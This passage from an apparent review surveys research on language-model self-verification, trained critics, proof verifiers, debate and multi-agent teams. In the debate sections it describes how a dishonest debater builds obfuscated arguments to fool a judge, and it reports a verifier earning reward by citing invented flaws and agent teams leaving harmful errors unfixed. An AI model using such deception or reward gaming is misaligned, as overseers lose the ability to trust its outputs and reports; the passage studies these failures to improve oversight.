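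When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics was 5 points or more, so the models could fix some errors they had not detected. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed attempts from mathematics and code optimisation. In 33 percent of them, the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61 percent it suggested the wrong fix. In the remaining 6 percent, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

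### Answering questions without the draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) make choosing what to check a separate step. A model writes a draft and then a list of questions that would test the facts in it. The model answers the questions, compares the answers with the draft, and writes a corrected version.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When the model answers verification questions about where each was born, it gives Chicago and Boston, so it can remove both names. It had the correct birthplaces but did not use them when writing the list.

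The method works best when the model can't see the draft while it answers, because models tend to repeat errors already in their context. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on Llama 65B with 56 questions that asked for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. Without checking, 17 percent of the names were correct. The share rose to 29 percent when the model wrote and answered its checking questions in a single prompt, with the draft in view, and to 36 percent when it answered them in a second prompt without the draft. Giving each checking question its own prompt produced 32 percent, so hiding the draft seems to matter more than separating the questions.

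The corrected lists were also much shorter. With the best version, the average number of wrong names per list fell by more than three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The original method uses no search, so every answer comes from the model's own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can therefore confirm wrong answers, a particular problem in specialised fields such as engineering. The check will usually miss errors that the model makes consistently.

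### Early negative results

Other researchers soon questioned whether models could correct their own reasoning at all. Jie Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that self-correction can fail when the model gets no outside feedback. Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models had trouble finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could often fix a mistake once someone told them where it was.

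*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a short program can check. One puzzle was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Checking a solution only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. GPT-4 criticised and revised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. This made the results worse on most of the puzzles, because GPT-4 rejected too many correct solutions.

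When a reliable program checked the solutions instead, the results improved substantially. Most of that improvement remained when the program gave no feedback and GPT-4 answered the same prompt repeatedly until a solution passed. The detailed criticism therefore added little to the benefit of a correct verdict.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. A chatbot receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. In one condition, the error is in the user's turn and the model replies to it. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the simplest example, the model corrects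 a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply starts with that statement, it ends the reply without correcting it.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems in which language models made real mistakes. The table shows how often 14 open models that had no reasoning mode, or had it switched off, went on to reach the right answer.

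| Type of problem | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui measures the gap as a relative loss of accuracy:

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

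For school mathematics, the averages in the table give a gap of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79 percent. The average gap across all models and problems was 64.5 percent. It was smaller for two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4 percent).

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3 percent on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently already able to correct many of these errors and needed only a prompt to continue.

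The likely cause of the gap is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several datasets used to train chatbots. In five datasets of ordinary conversations, at least three quarters of the examples contained no such words. In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no gap. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7 percent of the errors in its own turn. Turning reasoning on raised this to 84.3 percent, and adding "Wait" with reasoning still off raised it to 86.8 percent.

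Training had a similar effect. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, the gap between its accuracy on errors in the user's turn and on errors in its own turn shrank by 76 percent. On school mathematics, accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. A small part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's turn, which fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent.

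Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activations of two small models that depends on whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations toward the pattern for errors in the user's turn raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9 to as much as 31.4 percent, even though the error was still in the model's own turn. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so adding the word seems to work differently.

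### Planted and natural errors

The 64.5 percent figure is a ratio between two accuracies, measured on errors that the tested model did not make. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's own mistakes that it fails to correct, but Tsui states that it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

In a separate test using natural errors, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each received wrong answers they had given and left uncorrected, presented as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

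Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 89.5 percent of the planted errors in school mathematics when they were in the user's turn, but from only 6.4 percent of its own errors on another set of mathematics problems. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the second figure to 12.5 percent. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison is inexact. Some difference is expected, though, because an experimenter can plant an error in a problem the model could easily solve, whereas a natural error is always on a problem the model has just got wrong.

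Tsui treats 4.3 to 10.8 percent as the minimum share of natural errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. In the remaining cases, the models may not have known the right answer or may have needed a different kind of prompt.

Presenting a draft as someone else's work is therefore worth trying, because it takes almost no effort, but it probably won't expose most natural errors. Self-Refine already does something similar by returning the draft in a new prompt, and ChatGPT still approved most of its own wrong mathematics answers.

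### Accepting one's own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied natural errors in more detail, using questions about medical images. It tested six small open models on five datasets. Each model answered a question and then, in a new conversation, received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted a little over 80 percent of their correct ones, so a model's approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

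Each model also judged the wrong answers of all six models, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how plausible each model's errors are. The odds of acceptance were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own. This is one reason to consider using a different model as the verifier.

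The models also tended to favour their own answers when these were correct. But in a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was about 7 points stronger for wrong answers, so a general preference for their own answers doesn't fully explain the effect.

Hiding the first answer, as Chain-of-Verification does with its draft, did little to help. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a follow-up analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3 percent of the second attempts were correct. A model can therefore repeat a mistake even when it can't see its first answer. This doesn't refute Chain-of-Verification, which asks narrower questions about facts in a text.

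The verdicts also depended little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the verifiers still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4 percent of the correct ones. Some of the replacements may have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the verifiers ignored the images.

These mistakes persist when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers. After five rounds of checking and revision, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5 to 5.9 percent had become correct. Average accuracy across all answers fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent.

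### Checking one visible difference

Jin and colleagues argue that these checks fail because the verifier solves the whole problem again. Their method, MirageCheck, reduces the problem to one small difference that the model can look for in the image. It applies only to answers the verifier has already accepted. The same model carries out every step in a new conversation.

Suppose a model says that a scan of a liver shows one lesion. MirageCheck has four steps:

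1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that there are two lesions.
2. In the step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "How many separate dark areas are there in the liver?"
3. In Measure, the model sees the image and the new question, but neither answer. It records what it observes.
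4. In Bind, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

The first answer stands only if the model picks it in the last step. The second answer helps define what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote against the first.

The table compares MirageCheck with simpler methods on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets. "Random rejection" withdraws approval from randomly chosen answers, to test whether being stricter is enough. "Answer again" withdraws approval whenever a second attempt disagrees with the first.

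| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Random rejection | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Answer again | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the ordinary check, but it rejected about twice as many correct ones and needed about nine requests to the model per answer. The extra requests alone don't explain the gain. In a smaller test on two datasets, a majority vote of nine ordinary checks accepted 76 percent of the wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56 percent.

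MirageCheck's average false acceptance rate over all five datasets was 39.5 or 44.8 percent, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy did not improve. Jin and colleagues don't explain what happens when the second answer matches the first, though their results suggest this is common for wrong answers.

A further experiment tested whether models can use the right evidence once they have it. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or the upper or lower half. With no extra information, they gave a correct verdict 48 percent of the time. Giving them the coordinate that settled the question raised this to only 57 percent, so they often failed to draw a simple conclusion from relevant evidence. Giving them a true but irrelevant coordinate instead lowered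 accuracy to 44 percent.

The same idea might help with the reliability coefficient of 0.974, which the cited paper reports for a different questionnaire. A verifier that reads the paper without seeing the claim and identifies which questionnaire the number describes is more likely to detect the mismatch than one that only searches for the number. But Jin and colleagues tested MirageCheck only on images, so its value for text is unknown.

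### Agents that run their own tests

A software agent can get evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgment by running what it has written. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one task, an agent had to finish a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. Its first version failed to compile. The error message identified the faulty line, and the agent corrected that line and recompiled the proof.

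The study covered ten models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. Three language models read the record of each run and identified when the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then recreated that solution in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare the results of the agent's own checks with those of the official tests.

Agents ran a check on 99.5 percent of their first complete solutions, although their instructions did not tell them to. When a check indicated an error, there was one 92.7 percent of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4 percent of those.

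Passing the agent's own checks was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct. On average, 32 of every 100 first solutions were correct. About 29 of those passed the checks, but so did about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. Luo and colleagues report that, on average, 51.5 percent of passing solutions were correct.

The table shows the results for four of the ten models.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
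|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of those they found. Their detection rate may be lower because they make fewer obvious mistakes, and the errors that remain are harder to detect. If an agent misinterprets a requirement, for instance, its test may repeat the mistake, and the wrong solution will pass.

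Even so, the work that agents did after their first complete solution was very useful. Across the ten models, average accuracy rose from 31.9 to 57.3 percent between the first solution and the final one. GPT-4 had done worse on most of the puzzles when it criticised its own answers, but it had no compiler or test results to guide it. (The tasks and models are very different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

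All ten models ran in the same agent framework, and a different framework might change how often they check their work. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three language models agreed with the human labels 77 to 87 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues then tried to train agents to check their work better. A small model produced a complete solution, and a stronger model took over to test and repair it. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's part of the successful runs, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's final accuracy from 26.6 to 36.3 percent. Training on complete runs by the stronger model raised it only to 27.7 percent, probably because those runs showed how to find and fix the stronger model's mistakes, which can be quite different from the small model's.

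## Critics and opponents that point to the flaw

The agents in the terminal study missed more than a third of their own errors. A developer can instead train a separate critic to look for such errors.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, from a GPT-4 model. It reads a question and an answer, then writes comments attached to quotations from the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained.

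People find it hard to judge a critique of code when they don't know whether the code has a bug. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on that model. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

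Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63 percent on code with natural errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique.

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, but it also invents more. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search. The program makes the critic start a new quotation, samples four ways to continue, keeps the best two and repeats, which gives 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest

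score = reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes three passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another quotes six and has a score of 0.7. If each quoted passage adds λ to the score, the longer critique scores higher when λ is 0.2 (1.9 to 1.6), but the shorter one does when λ is 0.05 (1.15 to 1.0). McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs. Contractors working alone invented even fewer bugs but missed more real ones.

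A critic can also help choose which answers to review again. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The comparison combines two effects, because CriticGPT both selected the answers and pointed reviewers to possible problems.

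### Critics for real software

CriticGPT's test programs were short. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15 to 31 percent of the issues human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when they also received the full files, and worse still with material from the rest of the project. The extra context gave them more places to look, which seems to have hurt them more than the added information about the change helped.

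Kumar's figures measure recall, the share of known issues that a critic finds. A critic could raise its recall by objecting to every line. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore reports both recall and a measure close to precision, the share of an agent's comments that a developer could act on. It tests agents on 584 pull requests that each contain a known bug.

The result also depends on what counts as finding an issue. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives credit only if a human judge can quote a passage from the AI's review that raises the same concern the human reviewer did, so a vague remark about the right file would not count.

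### Checking that the flaw exists

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a related problem when it trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward in training is

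R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

For a proof that deserves 0, the verifier earns the full reward by answering 0, even if the problem it describes doesn't exist.

DeepSeek's solution was a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, which reads the proof and the first verifier's analysis. It judges whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. Its own training data came from experts who had graded such analyses. The reward for the first verifier then became

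R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score backed by an invented flaw can earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this gain after helping to produce it, so the real improvement may be smaller.

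Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and DeepSeek used this to label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

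*ProofVerifier* (2026) also warns that training on verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning. Its second judge looks only for symptoms such as repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions, and doesn't reassess the mathematics. This kept training stable, but such a judge could pass a well-written account of a flaw that isn't there.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject a sentence but identify the wrong flaw. Suppose a critic rejects the sentence about the student questionnaire and gives the sample size of 1,509 as the error. The sample size is correct, but the coefficient of 0.974 is wrong, so a test that scores only verdicts marks the rejection as correct. The generator will then change the sample size and leave the coefficient as it is.

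*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that can detect the targeting problem. Experts marked the errors in long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. A model labels each solution correct or incorrect and describes the error in any it labels incorrect, and a second model compares that description with the expert's. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o labeled solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but described the errors less well.

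In one of the tests, the model has to explain what is wrong with an argument about whether a program works. Each argument reaches the right verdict but misidentifies the program's errors. The best model's explanation matched the expert's 40 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. Human programmers scored 26 percent on the same test, so some of the difficulty may be that experts disagree about which error to name. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

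Newer models have the same weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models and had mathematicians annotate every step. The annotators separated fatal errors from easily repaired slips, because the first mistake in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason | Correct proofs rejected |
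|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the wrong proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer proofs, and about one in thirteen of its rejections had this problem. A strict verifier probably gets some verdicts right by objecting to something harmless in a proof that also has a real error.

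Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller verifier. Rewarding it for correct verdicts lowered its false acceptance rate from 48 to 33 percent, and rewarding it for correct explanations as well lowered the rate to 28 percent. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the second drop could be due to chance.

### Rejecting on any one objection

Several checks of the same proof often give different results, so a system needs a rule for combining them. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any check finds an error. Majority voting, the more familiar rule, hardly improved the verifier in their tests.

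A small calculation shows why. Suppose one check finds a subtle flaw 30 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 2 percent of the time. If nine checks are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Flawed proof rejected | Correct proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 2% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | Almost never |
| Any one of nine | 96% | 17% |

Most of the nine checks miss the flaw, so a majority vote discards the few that find it. Assuming that the checks are independent can overstate the benefit of repeating them, because if the model can't recognise a flaw at all, all nine checks will miss it.

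Huang and colleagues' best method also changes which part of the proof the model checks. The model checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With three levels, this takes at most seven checks. On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, the published scores imply that GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate fell from about 34 to 18 percent. Its false rejection rate rose from 8 to 15 percent.

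Many of these apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. The researchers reread 70 proofs that the graders had marked correct and a verifier had rejected, and sorted the objections:

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

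For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 objections identified a critical error. For Qwen3-30B, almost all the objections were baseless, so the rule is risky with a weak verifier. The sample is small, and the people who reread the proofs had also developed the method. By contrast, Kong and colleagues, whose annotators had analysed every proof in full, attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. How many false alarms turn out to be real errors therefore seems to depend heavily on how carefully people labelled the data.

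### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Repeated checks cover a proof evenly, but in debate an opponent chooses what to check and is rewarded for winning. One model defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The opponent picks the subclaim it considers weakest, and the first model splits that one further. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle.

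Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example about code review. Here it is with invented numbers, for a model that claims its program works:

1. The coding model splits the claim into ten, one for each function. The opponent picks one function and names an input for which it returns the wrong value.
2. The coding model traces the function on that input in ten steps. The opponent disputes only the step that calls an outside library.
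3. The coding model lists ten facts about the library, one of which is that the production server runs the version described in the documentation. The opponent says that the server runs an older version.

The judge looks up the version number and doesn't need to read the program. The full argument would have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 statements of this size. If one is false, a single random check has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. The opponent can direct the judge to it, but only if the opponent knows which branch to follow at every level.

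Without an opponent to point to the flaw, the judge has to choose what to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person who questions a single model about a conference schedule. If the schedule has J requirements and at least one conflict, checking a random requirement finds a conflict with a probability of at least 1/J. With 20 requirements and one conflict, the person must check 18 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. The paper also cites experiments in which judges were more accurate when watching two models debate than when questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

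A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) counters this with *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. In the software example, the opponent could ask a copy from the first round which library version the program needs. If the copy's answer contradicts what the debater says in the third round, the opponent can show the judge both.

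The 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* raises a different concern, that debate could reward the more defensible answer over the more accurate one. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that has to predict the next word of a technical document. It may recognise the likeliest word from patterns it can't put into an argument, while another word is easier to defend.

### A flaw that neither side can find

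Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be the product of smaller ones but that nobody had factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and offers two subclaims, that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that factors exist, so one subclaim must be false. But knowing which one to challenge at every step would amount to factoring the number.

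The honest debater could point to the test, but the dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the test must also contain a mistake that neither of them can locate. The judge then sees two long arguments and a vague objection to each. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, because factoring is known to be hard, but they saw no such warning sign in their physics debates.

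The dishonest debater can build such an argument step by step. At each step, it assumes a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After enough steps, it has probably assumed several false subclaims, which it can use to support almost any conclusion.

Honest arguments can be as long and fragile as dishonest ones. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole argument is sound only 37 percent of the time. A judge would have to tell steps that are certain from steps that are 99 percent likely, and people can't do that reliably. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when random checks would also find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. This removes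 much of the advantage of having an opponent choose which steps to check.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Prover-estimator debate* changes the opponent's task. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last one. In the last round, the prover's reward is

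reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

where direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and truth is 1 or 0.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average reward is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. The estimator can therefore resist the false argument without finding the flaw.

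Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, using little more computation than the prover does. But the theorem has conditions. To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion its argument raises. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

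The constant ρ is small for an argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Under the theorem, an honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of splitting. With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so the reward for honesty can be very small.

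The computation required also limits how finely the prover can split a claim. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Prover-estimator debate avoids accepting obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't locate their flaws. It also rejects true claims whose only available arguments are fragile. For someone correcting a report, this is much less useful than learning which sentence is wrong. The result is purely theoretical so far, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability because the original theorem contained an error.

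### Who checks the whole in a team of agents

Debate assigns one participant to find errors, but a team of agents that share a task may have no one assigned to do so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because even one that selected patients perfectly would have to treat 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharge the rest at $500 each, an average of $1,445.

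With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than 5 for two weaker models. Part of the gap reflects a choice to save money rather than missed errors.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer had one module, and the teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they noticed less often that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents treated the problem as somebody else's.

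The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged across models. The last column shows the advantage that remains after a regression accounts for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
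| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules. The agents decided for themselves whether to test, so the regression can't prove that testing caused the difference.

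Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

The evidence is weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and the other models' teams were 12 to 17 points worse. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the difference for only one of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a document still worked best, although it left a gap of 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

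## Why fluent and confident errors are accepted

A well-written error can get past a verifier for several reasons. It may lack the obvious defects, such as contradictions, that expose other errors. Its confident wording may influence the verdict. And if the verifier uses hedges to decide where to look, it may never check a claim that has none. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

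### Errors without obvious defects

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge their own and one another's answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each model answered every question 64 times. Acting as verifiers, the models then judged up to eight of those answers per question, half of them wrong where possible. They did not have the correct answer, and they had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

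The better a model was at solving problems, the harder its errors were to detect. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. This comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so differences in which problems the models failed don't explain the gap. Most verifiers already accepted over 70 percent of correct answers, and that share rose only mildly with stronger generators.

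This can cancel much of the benefit of a better generator. Suppose an older model gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong and a newer one gets 12 wrong. At the two false acceptance rates above, the verifier would accept about ten wrong answers from each.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These surface defects became less common as generators improved. When a strong model overlooked a case early in a solution, the later steps tended to be consistent with the mistake, so nothing looked out of place.

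The pattern held across subjects and for nearly all verifiers, but the explanation is less certain. Nobody tested whether verifiers would accept more of the weak models' wrong answers if the defects were removed. Verifiers may also accept a strong generator's mistakes because they would make the same ones. And if some answer keys are wrong, a strong model's correct answer would count as an error that the verifier "missed". However, the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes related evidence from a large controlled experiment, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

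Verifiers accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to detect errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake in their own solution can lead them to misjudge the answer. In one group of hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's false rejections involved such a mistake.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, however good the verifier was at mathematics. With strong generators, GPT-4o was barely more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. Discarding the answers that either verifier rejected raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, but it also rejected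 more correct answers.

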